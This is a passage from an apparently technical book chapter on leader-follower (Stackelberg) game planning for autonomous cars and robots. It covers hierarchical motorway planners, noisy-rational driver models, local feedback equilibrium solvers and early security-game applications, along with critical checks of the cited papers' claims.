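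Physics largely determines a car's path over the next half-second, but the car could do many different things over five seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second can brake at about 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. After half a second of full braking, it is only 1 metre behind where it would have been at constant speed. The difference grows to 16 metres after two seconds and about 94 metres after five.

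But half a second is too short to plan an overtaking manoeuvre, so Fisac and colleagues use two planners. The strategic planner solves a feedback Stackelberg game over five seconds with a simplified model of the cars. The tactical planner computes the actual steering and acceleration for the next half-second with a detailed model.

### The five-second game

The strategic game has ten steps of half a second each. At each step the driver responds only to the car's current move.

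Two cars have eight state variables, which is too many for a grid, as in the patrol boat example. Fisac and colleagues assume a straight motorway, so they can replace the cars' two positions along the road with the gap between them. They also replace the two speeds with the relative speed, assume that both cars point roughly along the road, and let each car choose its sideways speed directly. This leaves four variables: the gap, the relative speed and each car's sideways position. A simpler version keeps the human driver in the left lane, which leaves three.

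The three-number grid has $101\times17\times43$ points, or 73,831 states. The four-number grid has $75\times12\times12\times21$, or 226,800. The patrol boats' eight-number grid had 25.6 billion.

The algorithm is the ordinary feedback recursion with one change: the driver's response is random. All values are zero at the end of the five seconds. For each state $x$, car action $u$ and response $v$, the algorithm computes $Q^F(x,u,v)$, the driver's reward for this step plus the driver's value in the next state. It converts these numbers into probabilities $P(v\mid x,u)$ and then chooses the car's action by solving

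$$\max_u\sum_vP(v\mid x,u)\left[r^L(x,u,v)+V^L_{k+1}(x')\right],$$

where $r^L$ is the car's reward for the step, $x'$ is the next state and $V^L_{k+1}$ is the car's value there. Each player's value at $x$ is its average result over the driver's possible responses.

Fisac and colleagues computed these values in advance and stored them in a table. A real car would need tables for many road situations, unless its hardware were fast enough to solve the game in real time.

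### A driver who usually picks the better action

The probabilities come from the noisy-rational formula

$$P(v\mid x,u)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^F(x,u,v)}}{\sum_{w}e^{\beta Q^F(x,u,w)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the driver's possible actions $w$. The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, a term from physics. At $\beta=0$ the driver picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the driver becomes more and more likely to pick the best action.

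Suppose the car starts to merge and the driver can either make room or hold speed. Making room is worth 2 more to the driver than holding speed. With $\beta=1$, the probability that the driver makes room is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. With $\beta=0.3$, it is 0.65.

Suppose the car gains 3 if it merges and the driver makes room, loses 10 if it merges and the driver doesn't, and gets 0 if it waits. Merging is worth 1.45 on average when $\beta=1$, so the car merges, but −1.61 when $\beta=0.3$, so the car waits. The driver's preferences are the same in both cases, but the planner assigns a lower probability to the driver acting on them when $\beta=0.3$.

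The modeller needs to choose both $\beta$ and the list of actions carefully. The formula multiplies $\beta$ by the rewards, so making every reward ten times larger has the same effect as making $\beta$ ten times larger, and a value of $\beta$ means nothing without the units of the reward. The formula also gives more weight to any kind of action that appears several times in the list. If the modeller splits "hold speed" into three nearly identical actions, the probability of making room drops from 0.88 to 0.71 with $\beta$ still at 1, and the car waits even though the driver has not changed.

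Fisac and colleagues use the formula both to describe imperfect drivers and to allow for errors in their own model. A driver may make mistakes, or may respond perfectly to a reward that the planner has misjudged. A low $\beta$ makes the car more cautious in either case, but better data on what drivers want would fix only the planner's error.

Sadigh uses the same formula to estimate whether the human driver is attentive or distracted. Suppose an attentive driver makes room with probability 0.88 and a distracted one with probability 0.5, and the two types are equally likely at first. If the driver makes room, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 0.64. If not, it falls to 0.19. Sadigh's planner rewards the car for reducing this uncertainty, so the car sometimes nudges towards the next lane to see how the driver responds. It pulls back if the driver seems distracted.

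### Joining the two planners

The tactical planner looks five steps of a tenth of a second ahead. It maximises the reward over those steps plus the strategic value of the state in which they end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{M}r^L(x_t,u_t,v_t)+V^L\big(g(x_M)\big),\qquad M=5.$$

Here $g$ converts the detailed state into the three or four numbers used in the strategic game. The car uses only the strategic game's values and never carries out its actions. The values show whether a position half a second from now is likely to lead to a good outcome over the following five seconds. If overtaking on the right looks promising, positions further to the right have higher values, and the tactical planner steers towards them.

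In their main tests, Fisac and colleagues leave the influence term out of the tactical planner. The planner alternates between improving the car's plan against the driver's predicted path and updating that prediction. As in the duopoly, this makes the half-second plan a solution to a simultaneous game, so the car leads only in the strategic game.

The approach still requires a lot of the driver, who must estimate how a game between the two cars will develop over the next five seconds rather than know the car's plan. Fisac and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as drivers don't have to think about detailed vehicle dynamics. The 2016 planner was designed without this assumption because people don't solve games in everyday tasks. Neither group directly tested which model predicts real drivers better.

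### Three manoeuvres on a simulated motorway

The tests took place on a simulated two-lane motorway. Both cars preferred the left lane. The autonomous car also had a slightly higher target speed than the human driver and a reward for being ahead. A maneuver succeeded if the autonomous car ended up in front of the human driver in the left lane.

| Starting position of the car | Tactical planner alone | With the three-number game | With the four-number game |
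|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the right lane (easy merge) | Merges slowly | Merges quickly | Merges quickly |
| Behind, in the right lane (hard merge) | Overtakes but does not merge | Overtakes and merges | Overtakes and merges |
| Behind, in the same lane (overtaking) | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Changes lane, overtakes and returns | Tailgates first, then overtakes |

With the four-number game, the planner can take into account that the driver may change lanes. The car therefore drives up close behind, which gives the driver a reason to move over. If the driver stays in the left lane, the car passes on the right.

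Fisac and colleagues stress that the car's behaviour depends on the reward its designer chooses, so solving the game doesn't by itself make a car aggressive. Here the reward produced tailgating and, in the three-number version, a top speed of 39.94 m/s (about 144 km/h), almost 5 m/s above the car's target. To prevent this, a designer could penalise the car for pressuring other drivers.

Lowering the inverse temperature $\beta$ changed the car's behavior as the small example predicts. The car overtook with $\beta=1$ but stayed behind with values below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made a collision more likely.

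The demonstrations used one simulated driver and one autonomous car. The simulated driver correctly predicted the car's path for the next half-second, which a distracted person would not do. Fisac and colleagues report no success rates over many random starts. Extending the method to heavy traffic would be difficult, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

### Was the longer horizon enough?

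The strategic game both looks further ahead and changes what the driver knows. To find out which helped, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner from half a second to two seconds and removed the strategic values. They started its search from several paths so that it would not get stuck near a bad one. This planner was too slow for real-time use, and extending it further was not feasible.

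The two-second planner still failed to overtake, with or without the influence term, even when the simulated driver knew the car's plan. Fisac and colleagues conclude that the strategic game helps mainly because its assumption about what the driver knows is better.

This test does not fully support that conclusion, because the planner planned only two seconds ahead instead of five. A lane change takes about 1.5 seconds by the paper's estimate, so the two needed to overtake do not fit into a two-second plan. The planner may have stayed behind for that reason. A fairer comparison would give an open-loop planner the simplified dynamics and the full five seconds.

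Their other test is more informative. The human driver held a constant 24 metres per second and ignored the car. At every step, the two-second planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second to get out of the way. The driver never did, so the car had to brake abruptly and remained behind. The planner's false assumption about the driver clearly caused the problem, although Fisac and colleagues do not report how the hierarchical planner performed with the same driver.

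Adding the influence term to the hierarchical planner led to a collision in the hard merge, when the car moved into the left lane before it had passed the driver. This happened with both versions of the strategic game. In other situations the term made no difference, and it took a lot of computation, so Fisac and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

The paper attributes the collisions to the planner's assumption that the driver will make way in advance. This can't be the whole explanation, since the simulated driver did know the car's path for the next half-second, as the tactical planner assumed. The planner may also have used the wrong objective for the driver. It assumed that the driver's objective, too, included the strategic value of the final position, while the simulated driver was a simpler short-term optimiser.

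### Planning for the worst response

A planner can avoid relying on the driver's cooperation by preparing for the most harmful response. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, treat the interaction as a zero-sum game. The robot commits to an open-loop plan $u$, and the human answers with the sequence $v$ that makes the robot's cost $J$ as high as possible:

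$$\min_u\max_vJ(x,u,v).$$

This human also knows the robot's whole plan, but here the assumption makes the robot more careful, because a person who can't foresee the plan can do no more harm than one who can. In the 2016 model, the driver used the same knowledge to make room, so a planner that overestimated what the driver knew could steer the car into a gap the driver hadn't opened.

The method first approximates the interaction as a linear-quadratic game, which it can solve quickly, and uses the solution as a starting plan. It then improves the plan by random search. An inner loop makes small random changes to the human's actions and keeps those that raise the robot's cost. An outer loop changes the robot's actions and keeps the changes that lower that cost. Both loops occasionally accept a change in the wrong direction to avoid getting stuck. The robot repeats the search at every time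 step.

The search accepts a bad change with a probability given by an exponential formula with an inverse temperature, much like the noisy-rational response. It uses the formula as a computational tool, not as a model of human behaviour.

The printed algorithm has a weakness related to the influence term. It compares each new robot plan with the old one using the human response it found for the old plan. Suppose a drone chooses a position between −1 and 1, and a person then moves as far from it as possible in the same range. The drone's cost is the squared distance between them, so its best position is 0, where the cost is at most 1. If the search has found the person at 1, it will accept moves towards 1, even though the person could then go to −1 and raise the cost to as much as 4. The next inner loop may find this response, but only after the search has accepted the worse plan.

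A robot that plans for the worst from everyone may never finish its task. Christie and Losey therefore let the designer limit how far the robot assumes the human could depart from a predicted path. In their simulations, a wider limit reduced collisions but made the robot take longer routes. Any guarantee holds only if the human stays within this limit and the search has found the worst response.

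The driving simulation used to test the method had nonlinear dynamics, and the exact solution took more than an hour to compute. The random search ran in real time and came closer to the exact solution's cost than methods that relied on linear-quadratic approximations alone. When the game was itself linear-quadratic, all the methods had similar costs.

In another experiment, 24 people walked around a room collecting Lego blocks while a small drone circled it. The new method brought the drone within half a metre of people significantly less often than an established linear-quadratic method did, without reducing the number of laps the drone completed. People also rated the new method as safer and more attentive. The paper labels its tests as F-tests, but the reported p-values fit the statistics only if these are t-values. If they are F-values, the difference in close approaches is still significant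 at the 5% level, but the differences in ratings are not.

### Who should count as the leader?

Each of these planners makes the machine the leader. Lin and Tian (2025) survey many such models for motorways, slip roads, roundabouts and racing in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*. They see anticipation as the main advantage of leader-follower models over simultaneous ones, since a car that predicts the other driver's reaction can choose better and potentially safer manoeuvres. The main drawback is that the car must solve one optimisation problem inside another in real time. The collisions in Fisac and colleagues' hard merge show that anticipation improves safety only if the predicted reaction is right.

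*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a more recent survey, recommends a leader-follower game when a car clearly commits to a manoeuvre before the other driver responds, and a simultaneous game when the two drivers are still negotiating. The survey describes the follower as the hardest part to model, because the model has to include the driver's intentions and reaction time as well as the car's motion.

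In practice, the designer often assigns the roles. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) has an input that is set to 1 if the autonomous car leads and 0 if it follows. Its driver model also breaks ties in the leader's favour, which is a risky assumption if a tie means the other driver is equally willing to yield or not yield.

The human driver may not agree with the assigned roles, and if each driver expects the other to yield, they may crash. Similarly, in the duopoly, if both firms believe they are the leader, each produces 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

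In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), either the human or the robot can be a leader or a follower, and both can have the same role. A follower does not need to know the leader's plan, because it chooses the action with the best worst-case result. Suppose braking always gives a driver a loss of 1, while holding speed gives a loss of 10 if the other car merges and 0 if it doesn't. A follower brakes, because its worst possible loss is then 1 instead of 10. A leader assumes that the other driver will reason this way, and plans accordingly.

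A planner can then estimate the other driver's role from how they move. According to *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026), earlier work on forced merging treated the roles as uncertain and updated its estimates of them from observed paths. But such methods assume that the drivers are playing some leader-follower game, and researchers know less about whether real drivers interact this way.

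## Two cars merging: computing a local feedback equilibrium

Fisac and colleagues could solve their motorway game on a grid only because they had reduced the state of the two cars to three or four numbers. Li and colleagues keep all eight numbers, which are two position coordinates, a speed and a heading for each car. They keep this manageable by solving the feedback game along one trajectory instead of in every state. In their test case, two lanes merge into one, and the leader has to move over in front of a follower who is slightly behind and slightly faster.

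### What "local" means

In the exact recursion, each player picks the best of all possible actions. A local equilibrium requires only that no small change would help. Write each player's cost from stage $t$ onward as

$$Z^F_t(x,u,v)=\ell^F_t(x,u,v)+V^F_{t+1}\big(f_t(x,u,v)\big),$$

$$Z^L_t(x,u)=\ell^L_t\big(x,u,\pi^F_t(x,u)\big)+V^L_{t+1}\big(f_t(x,u,\pi^F_t(x,u))\big).$$

Either cost is infinite if the action breaks one of that player's constraints, such as a minimum distance between the cars. A trajectory $(x^*,u^*,v^*)$ is a local feedback Stackelberg equilibrium if there is some $\varepsilon>0$ such that, at every stage,

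$$Z^L_t(x^*_t,u)\ge Z^L_t(x^*_t,u^*_t)\quad\text{whenever }\|u-u^*_t\|\le\varepsilon,$$

$$Z^F_t(x^*_t,u^*_t,v)\ge Z^F_t(x^*_t,u^*_t,v^*_t)\quad\text{whenever }\|v-v^*_t\|\le\varepsilon.$$

When the leader compares choices of $u$, it accounts for the follower's response $\pi^F_t(x,u)$, which changes with $u$. But that response only has to be a local minimum of the follower's cost, and if there are several local minima, the definition allows any of them.

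### The follower's response as a constraint

The textbook method substitutes the follower's policy into the leader's cost, but for two cars with curved paths nobody has a formula for that policy. Li and colleagues instead treat the follower's action as another unknown in the leader's problem and add the response as a constraint. At stage $t$ the leader minimises its total remaining cost subject to

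$$x_{\tau+1}=f_\tau(x_\tau,u_\tau,v_\tau),\qquad v_\tau=\pi^F_\tau(x_\tau,u_\tau),\qquad \tau=t,\dots,T,$$

and to its own constraints. The follower solves a similar problem. It takes the leader's current action as given and expects $u_\tau=\pi^L_\tau(x_\tau)$ at later stages. The problems are nested, because each policy that appears as a constraint is the solution of another problem further down the order of play.

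A local optimum under well-behaved constraints satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These assign each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how much the player's cost would change if the constraint shifted slightly. This game has multipliers for the dynamics, for each limit on the road, and for each response that a player anticipates.

The last stage of the trolley game shows what the extra multiplier does. With the trolley at distance 1, the leader minimises $u^2+(1+u+v)^2$ subject to $v=\pi(u)$. Calling the multiplier $\psi$ and the final position $x_2=1+u+v$, the conditions are

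$$2u+2x_2+\psi\,\pi'(u)=0,\qquad 2x_2-\psi=0,\qquad 2v+2x_2=0.$$

The last equation is the follower's condition, and differentiating it gives $\pi'(u)=-1/2$. The solution is $u=-0.2$, $v=-0.4$ and $\psi=0.8$, as before. The multiplier $\psi$ means that if the follower pushed 0.01 harder, the leader's cost would fall by about 0.008. Without the term $\psi\,\pi'(u)$, the equations give the simultaneous solution, in which each player pushes 1/3.

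The leader's equations contain the slope of the follower's policy but not the policy itself. The follower's conditions are part of the same system, so the follower's action in any solution agrees with its policy. Needing only the slope makes the method practical, because a computer can find the slope at one point without knowing the policy anywhere else.

### Why the derivatives pile up

Finding the slope of a player's policy requires differentiating that player's KKT conditions. If those conditions already contain the slope of another player's policy, differentiating them produces a second derivative. The player who decides just before then needs a third derivative, and so on. Over 20 steps, two players make 40 decisions in turn, so the conditions for the first decision involve the 39th derivative of the last policy. Because that policy depends on eight state variables and the leader's two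 controls, its 39th derivative would contain about 1.7 billion distinct numbers for each of the follower's controls.

Li and colleagues avoid this by replacing each policy with a quasi-policy, a linear approximation around the current trajectory whose higher derivatives are zero. They took the idea from *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021), which developed it for games with simultaneous moves.

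The approximation can change the answer. Suppose players A, B and C choose numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn. C always chooses $c=b^2$. B minimizes $(b-a)^2+c$, so B's best choice is $b=a/2$. A minimizes $a^2+(1-b)^2$ by choosing $a=0.4$, which gives a value of 0.80.

With quasi-policies, B's own choice is still correct, but the method predicts B's reaction to a change in $a$ by treating C's response as linear in $b$. If $c$ rose by a fixed amount $k$ for each unit of $b$, B would choose $a-k/2$, which changes one for one with $a$. The method therefore overestimates A's influence on B by a factor of two. A chooses $a=2/3$, and its cost is 0.89.

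Such errors can occur only with at least three decisions in a row. A single stage with one leader and one follower has only two, and the leader's equations use the exact slope of the follower's policy. In a longer game, the latest decision the error can affect is the follower's choice at the second-to-last stage, and from there it can affect every earlier decision.

### Softening the constraints

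Inequality constraints, such as a limit on an action or position, cause a different problem. They generally give the policy a kink, where it has no slope, even in a linear-quadratic (LQ) game. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which a single player minimises $(u-x)^2$ subject to $u\ge0$. The best action is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

The exact KKT conditions require either the constraint's multiplier $\gamma$ or its slack (the distance from the limit, here $u$ itself) to be zero. An interior-point method replaces this either-or condition with

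$$\gamma u=\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small positive number. Since the other condition is $2(u-x)=\gamma$, the softened policy is

$$u=\frac{x+\sqrt{x^2+2\rho}}{2}.$$

This is a smooth curve that stays above zero. With $\rho=0.01$, the action at $x=0.5$ is 0.510 instead of 0.5, and at $x=-0.5$ it is 0.010 instead of 0. As $\rho$ shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the kinked policy.

Li and colleagues use the same example to support the quasi-policy approximation. The second derivative of the softened policy is $\rho/(x^2+2\rho)^{3/2}$, which vanishes as $\rho$ shrinks if $x$ is not zero. They prove a similar result for LQ games with constraints whenever the exact policy is differentiable at the solution. But at the kink, $x=0$, the second derivative is about $0.35/\sqrt{\rho}$, so it rises from 3.5 to 35 as $\rho$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The approximation is therefore least reliable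 when a constraint is about to bind, for instance when a car is about to reach the minimum distance.

### The algorithm

The solver for nonlinear games works as follows.

1. Guess a trajectory, for example by setting all actions to zero and simulating where the cars would go. Give every inequality a slack and a multiplier of 1, set the other multipliers to zero, and start with $\rho=1$.
2. Build an LQ game around the current trajectory by linearising the dynamics and constraints and taking a quadratic approximation of each player's Lagrangian (its cost combined with its constraints, weighted by their multipliers).
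3. Work backward from the last stage. At each stage, write the follower's KKT conditions, compute the slope of its quasi-policy, and use that slope in the leader's conditions. Pass the leader's slope to the stage before.
4. Stack all the conditions into one system $K_\rho(z)=0$, where $z$ contains the states, actions, slacks and multipliers, and solve the linear equations $\nabla K_\rho\,\Delta z=-K_\rho(z)$ for a Newton step.
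5. Try the full step. If a slack or an inequality multiplier would stop being positive, or if the size of $K_\rho$ (the residual) would not fall enough, shorten the step and try again. If no usable step remains, report failure.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the residual is below a set tolerance. Then reduce $\rho$ and continue from the solution just found.
7. When $\rho$ is small enough, return the trajectory and a linear policy for each player at each stage.

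The starting trajectory may violate the inequality constraints, because each slack has to stay positive but only has to equal the actual distance from the limit once the solver has converged.

### How earlier solvers differ

Earlier solvers for feedback Stackelberg games also replaced a nonlinear game with a series of LQ games, but according to Li and colleagues, they took quadratic approximations only of the costs and so ignored curvature in the dynamics. For a single decision-maker, ignoring this curvature affects how quickly a solver converges but not which points satisfy its equations. In a leader-follower game, it can also change the solution, because the curvature helps determine the slope of the follower's policy.

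For example, let the next state be $(v-u)^2$, and let the follower minimise $v^2$ plus the next state. Its best response is $v=u/2$. Because the follower's cost is linear in the next state, a solver that linearises the dynamics will predict that the follower does not react to the leader. The influence term then disappears, and the leader plays as if moves were simultaneous. Approximating the Lagrangian instead keeps the curvature of the dynamics and gives the correct slope of one half.

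Laine and colleagues already used the Lagrangian, but their equations are for simultaneous moves, so they contain no multiplier for a response within the same stage. They also handle inequalities differently, with an active-set method that guesses which constraints bind, treats those as equalities, solves the resulting LQ game and revises the guess. With $m$ inequalities there are $2^m$ guesses, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially, while interior-point methods generally need polynomial time.

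The worst case does not always occur in practice. In a lane change with three cars and 100 time points, the solver of Laine and colleagues needed four outer iterations and 17 LQ solutions. In the first two iterations, it began to cycle between guesses, so it accepted its current point and continued. The paper gives no guarantee that the method converges.

### What the proofs guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that every local equilibrium satisfies their exact KKT conditions, provided that the active constraints are independent, each has a positive multiplier, and the policies are differentiable near the trajectory. Conversely, a trajectory that satisfies these conditions is a local equilibrium if each player's Lagrangian also curves upward along every small change compatible with the dynamics, the constraints and the other players' responses. Some equilibria fail this test because a cost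 such as $u^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum.

Both results use the true slopes of the policies, but the algorithm uses quasi-policies, so a residual of zero means only that the approximate equations hold. In the game with A, B and C, the approximate equations hold exactly at $a=2/3$, but this solution is not a local equilibrium because A could lower its cost by reducing $a$ slightly.

The convergence theorem is about the approximate equations. It assumes that the inverse of the approximate Jacobian (the matrix $\nabla K_\rho$) has size at most $D$, that the exact Jacobian changes at a limited rate, and that the two Jacobians differ by at most $\delta$, with $D\delta<1$. Far from a solution, each step then lowers the residual by at least a fixed amount. Close to one, each step lowers it by at least a fixed fraction:

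$$\|K_\rho(z+\hat\alpha\Delta z)\|\le\left(1-\tfrac12\hat\alpha(1-D\delta)\right)\|K_\rho(z)\|,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the longest step that always keeps the slacks and multipliers from becoming negative. Li and colleagues call this exponential convergence. An exact Newton method would do better near a solution, where it roughly squares the error at each step.

In the game with A, B and C, eliminating $c$ and all the multipliers leaves two equations in $a$ and $b$, for which $D$ is about 0.35 and $\delta$ is 2. The theorem then guarantees that each full step cuts the residual by at least about 15%. If A's multiplier for B's response stays in the system, $D$ rises to about 0.89, so $D\delta$ exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The steps in $a$ and $b$ are the same in both cases, and each one halves the residual of the two equations. Starting from zero, $a$ moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.625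 and 0.6875 as it converges to 2/3.

As printed, the theorem's assumptions cannot hold in a game with inequalities. They require the bound $D$ to hold at every point where slacks and multipliers are non-negative, but when a slack and its multiplier are both zero, the Jacobian has a row of zeros and so has no inverse. The proof needs the bound only at the points the algorithm visits, so assuming it only at those points repairs the result. For nonlinear games, the theorem also requires the LQ game in each iteration to meet the conditions, and nobody can check this before running the solver.

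Li and colleagues also bound the error in the slopes of the quasi-policies, but evaluating the bound requires the same high-order derivatives that the method was designed to avoid. The proof also contains a mistake. The slope of a policy is the inverse Jacobian multiplied by the derivative of the equations with respect to the state, but the proof multiplies by the residual instead, which gives the formula for a Newton step. For example, if B's cost is $(b-100a)^2+c$, the true slope of B's policy at $a=0$ is 50 and the quasi-policy's slope is 100, but the printed bound on the difference is 4.

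The distance between the computed trajectory and a true equilibrium is therefore unknown. Laine and colleagues warn that the two probably differ considerably in their version of the problem. Both groups still regard the quasi-policy solution as the closest computable approximation for long games.

### Ten simulated merges

In the merging experiment, the leader starts ahead and to the right of the follower, with a speed of 3.5 against the follower's 3.8. The leader tries to reach the middle of the remaining lane and match the follower's speed with little effort. The follower's objective penalizes its own effort and the fourth power of its heading angle, which favors driving straight. The cars must keep a minimum distance, stay on the road and respect limits on acceleration and turning. At the end of the 20 steps, they must have the same speed and the leader must point straight ahead.

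Li and colleagues sampled ten starting states, varying each of the eight numbers by up to 0.1. They reduced $\rho$ from 1 to $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. At each value of $\rho$ they plotted, the average residual fell at roughly the constant rate the theorem describes. In the one case whose path they show in detail, the starting guess drove the leader through the right-hand edge of the road, but by the sixth iteration both cars were on the road.

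These results show that the solver can handle eight state variables, curved dynamics and shared constraints. They provide less evidence about the quality of the solutions. Li and colleagues argue that their trajectories are local equilibria because each player's cost is strongly convex in its own controls. But this convexity is not enough to establish the sufficient condition, which also requires the true policy slopes and includes the curvature of the dynamics and of the distance constraint.

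The game is also an easy test of leadership because the follower's cost does not depend on the leader's position, so the follower reacts to the leader only through the shared constraints. A follower who wanted to stay in front would give the leader more to anticipate. The paper gives no solution times, involves no human drivers, and does not compare the result with a global solution, which would require a grid over eight variables.

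The published version adds a comparison with simultaneous play, in which two cars try to swap lanes. Li and colleagues report that the cars succeed with a leader and fail without one because of concern for safety. The printed costs do not explain this result. Let $p$ and $q$ be the cars' sideways positions, with targets of 1 and −1. The cost of missing the targets, minus the reward for staying apart, simplifies to

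$$\tfrac12(p+q)^2-2(p-q)+2.$$

Both players gain as $p$ rises and $q$ falls, even as the cars pass each other, so simultaneous players have no reason to stop halfway. In a one-step version that counts only positions and effort, each car moves 0.25 in its intended direction under simultaneous play. When one car leads, it moves 0.275 and the follower moves 0.253. These slightly larger moves do not explain why one pair would swap lanes and the other would not.

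### Four vehicles and four orders of leadership

With more than two vehicles, some may lead others while the rest choose simultaneously. *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to these mixed hierarchies. The user supplies a diagram of who leads whom, with at most one direct leader per vehicle. Each vehicle anticipates the responses of every vehicle below it and takes the plans of unrelated vehicles as given.

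The players here choose whole trajectories, so the solution is not a feedback equilibrium. The software uses a receding-horizon approach, solving the game again as play continues. The highest order of derivative depends on the length of the chain of leaders, not on the number of time steps. A chain of four vehicles involves third derivatives at most, so quasi-policies leave out far less than in a 20-step feedback game.

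In the simulation, vehicles 1, 2 and 4 form a convoy and vehicle 3 joins from a slip road. They plan ten steps of half a second each. Vehicle 1's cost has an extra term that rewards it for staying a set distance ahead of vehicle 3. Only the order of leadership changes across the four runs.

| Who leads whom | Who merges first |
|---|---|
| Nobody; all choose simultaneously | Vehicle 3 |
| 1 leads 2, and 2 leads 4; vehicle 3 is unrelated to them | Vehicle 3 |
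| 1 leads 2 and 3, and 2 leads 4 | Vehicle 1 |
| 1 leads 3, 3 leads 2, and 2 leads 4 | Vehicle 1 |

When vehicle 1 is the leader in the game with vehicle 3, it speeds up and stays in front because it expects vehicle 3 to adjust. Otherwise, it takes vehicle 3's plan as given and yields. Its position relative to the other convoy vehicles did not affect which vehicle went first.

Khan and colleagues report that all four outcomes were safe. Their solver cannot yet handle inequality constraints, so it penalizes collisions instead of forbidding them. Over ten random starts with one fixed hierarchy, the residual again fell at a steady rate. The solver also reproduced the solution of Li and colleagues' program on one of their examples, but this does not test the approximation because both programs use it.

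The hardware test used three small ground robots: a pursuer, a target trying to reach a goal, and a guard trying to keep the other two apart. The solver ran 93 times, averaging 13.6 milliseconds per run with a standard deviation of 2.8 milliseconds, well within the tenth of a second between planning steps. The paper is inconsistent about whom the guard leads. It is the pursuer in the formula, the target in the text, and both in a caption.

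All the costs in this game are quadratic, and the planned motion is linear. Khan and colleagues point out that for such games, quasi-policies are exact and a single Newton step finds the solution. The timing therefore shows that the software is fast, but not how long the nonlinear convoy takes to solve. The paper gives no time for the convoy.

### What a local solution can miss

A Newton method searches for any point that satisfies the equations, including points that are not equilibria. Suppose the leader's cost, with the follower's response included, is $(u^2-1)^2$, where $u=1$ means merging ahead of the other car, $u=-1$ means merging behind it, and $u=0$ means driving alongside it. The cost has equally low minima at $u=1$ and $u=-1$ and a local maximum at $u=0$, and its slope is zero at all three points. Starting from $u=0.2$, a Newton step leads to $-0.018$ and the next one almost exactly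 to 0. The line search accepts these steps because the residual falls at each one.

Checking the curvature afterwards would expose this mistake, but some methods build the check into the search. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) does this for one-shot games, using equations that attract the search only to points where both players' costs have the curvature an equilibrium requires. The algorithm succeeded in all 500 simulated trials, with a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the closest competing methods that also never failed.

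Even when the solution is a true local equilibrium, it depends on the starting guess, as with the patrol boat and the island. Li and colleagues used one guess for each starting state, that nobody steers or accelerates, so their experiment does not show how often other guesses would lead to a different solution. A planner can try several guesses and keep the solution with the lowest cost for the leader.

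That comparison is safe only if the solver has predicted the follower's move correctly, and a local solution may get it wrong. Suppose two cars in one lane must be at least 1 unit apart. The leader moves to 0.2. The follower wants to be at 0, and its penalty is the square of its distance from there. It can drop back to −0.8, for a penalty of 0.64, or speed up to 1.2, for a penalty of 1.44. No small change improves either position, so both satisfy the local definition. A solver that starts with the follower in front may predict that it will speed up, when a rational follower would drop back. Although the planner models the driver as rational, its limited computation then leads to the same kind of error as a wrong model of the driver.

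The solver's policies are also reliable only near the trajectory. In the one-step problem with $u\ge0$, the linear policy around $x=0.5$ is very close to $u=x$ when $\rho$ is small. If a disturbance moves the state to −0.5, this policy gives an action of about −0.5, which violates the constraint, whereas an exact feedback policy would give 0. Feedback equilibria are attractive because they protect against unexpected events, but these local policies lose much of that protection when the disturbance is large.

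Solving the game again from the new state restores some of it. This is consistent with what the players expected, unlike replanning with a fixed plan. The equations for the whole game include those for the later stages, so if nothing unexpected happens, the rest of the old solution still solves the new problem. Starting each search from the old solution saves time, but it also tends to keep the car heading for the same gap after the other one has become better.

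## Security games against people: followers with limited cognition

The merging solver reduces the planner's computation but still assumes that the other driver makes a best response. Security researchers have tested that assumption on people in games small enough to solve exactly, so limited computing power cannot explain any poor result for the leader.

Since August 2007, a program called ARMOR has used a Stackelberg game to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and a similar program assigns air marshals to flights. According to Pita (2012), in *The Human Element*, all such systems except one for the US Coast Guard assumed that attackers are perfectly rational and know the exact patrol probabilities.

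### An optimal strategy with no margin for error

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) uses a small game in which the leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing action a with probability $p$, and the follower knows $p$ but not which action the leader will draw. The follower expects $p$ from c and $2(1-p)$ from d. The leader gets $3+p$ if the follower plays d and $1+p$ if the follower plays c, so it wants the highest $p$ at which the follower will still play d. This is $p=2/3$, which gives the leader about 3.67.

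At that point the follower is indifferent between c and d, and if it picks c, the leader gets 1.67. A follower who slightly overestimates $p$ will pick c, and a perfectly rational follower with no wish to help the leader may do the same. If the leader lowers $p$ to 0.5, it gives up only 0.17, and the follower gets 1 from d but 0.5 from c.

The leader's best strategy is often at such a point, because the leader adjusts its strategy in its own favour until the follower is about to switch. In the game above, the follower's smallest possible mistake reduces the leader's payoff by more than half. Small mistakes usually do less damage in games with continuous actions. If the follower in the duopoly produces $\delta$ units too many, it loses $\delta^2$ and the leader loses $6\delta$.

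### Two assumptions about human followers

Pita and colleagues designed an algorithm called COBRA (Combined Observability and Bounded Rationality Assumption) to protect the leader against such mistakes. It assumes that people may choose any response that gives them a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of their best, and it maximizes the leader's payoff in the worst case among these responses.

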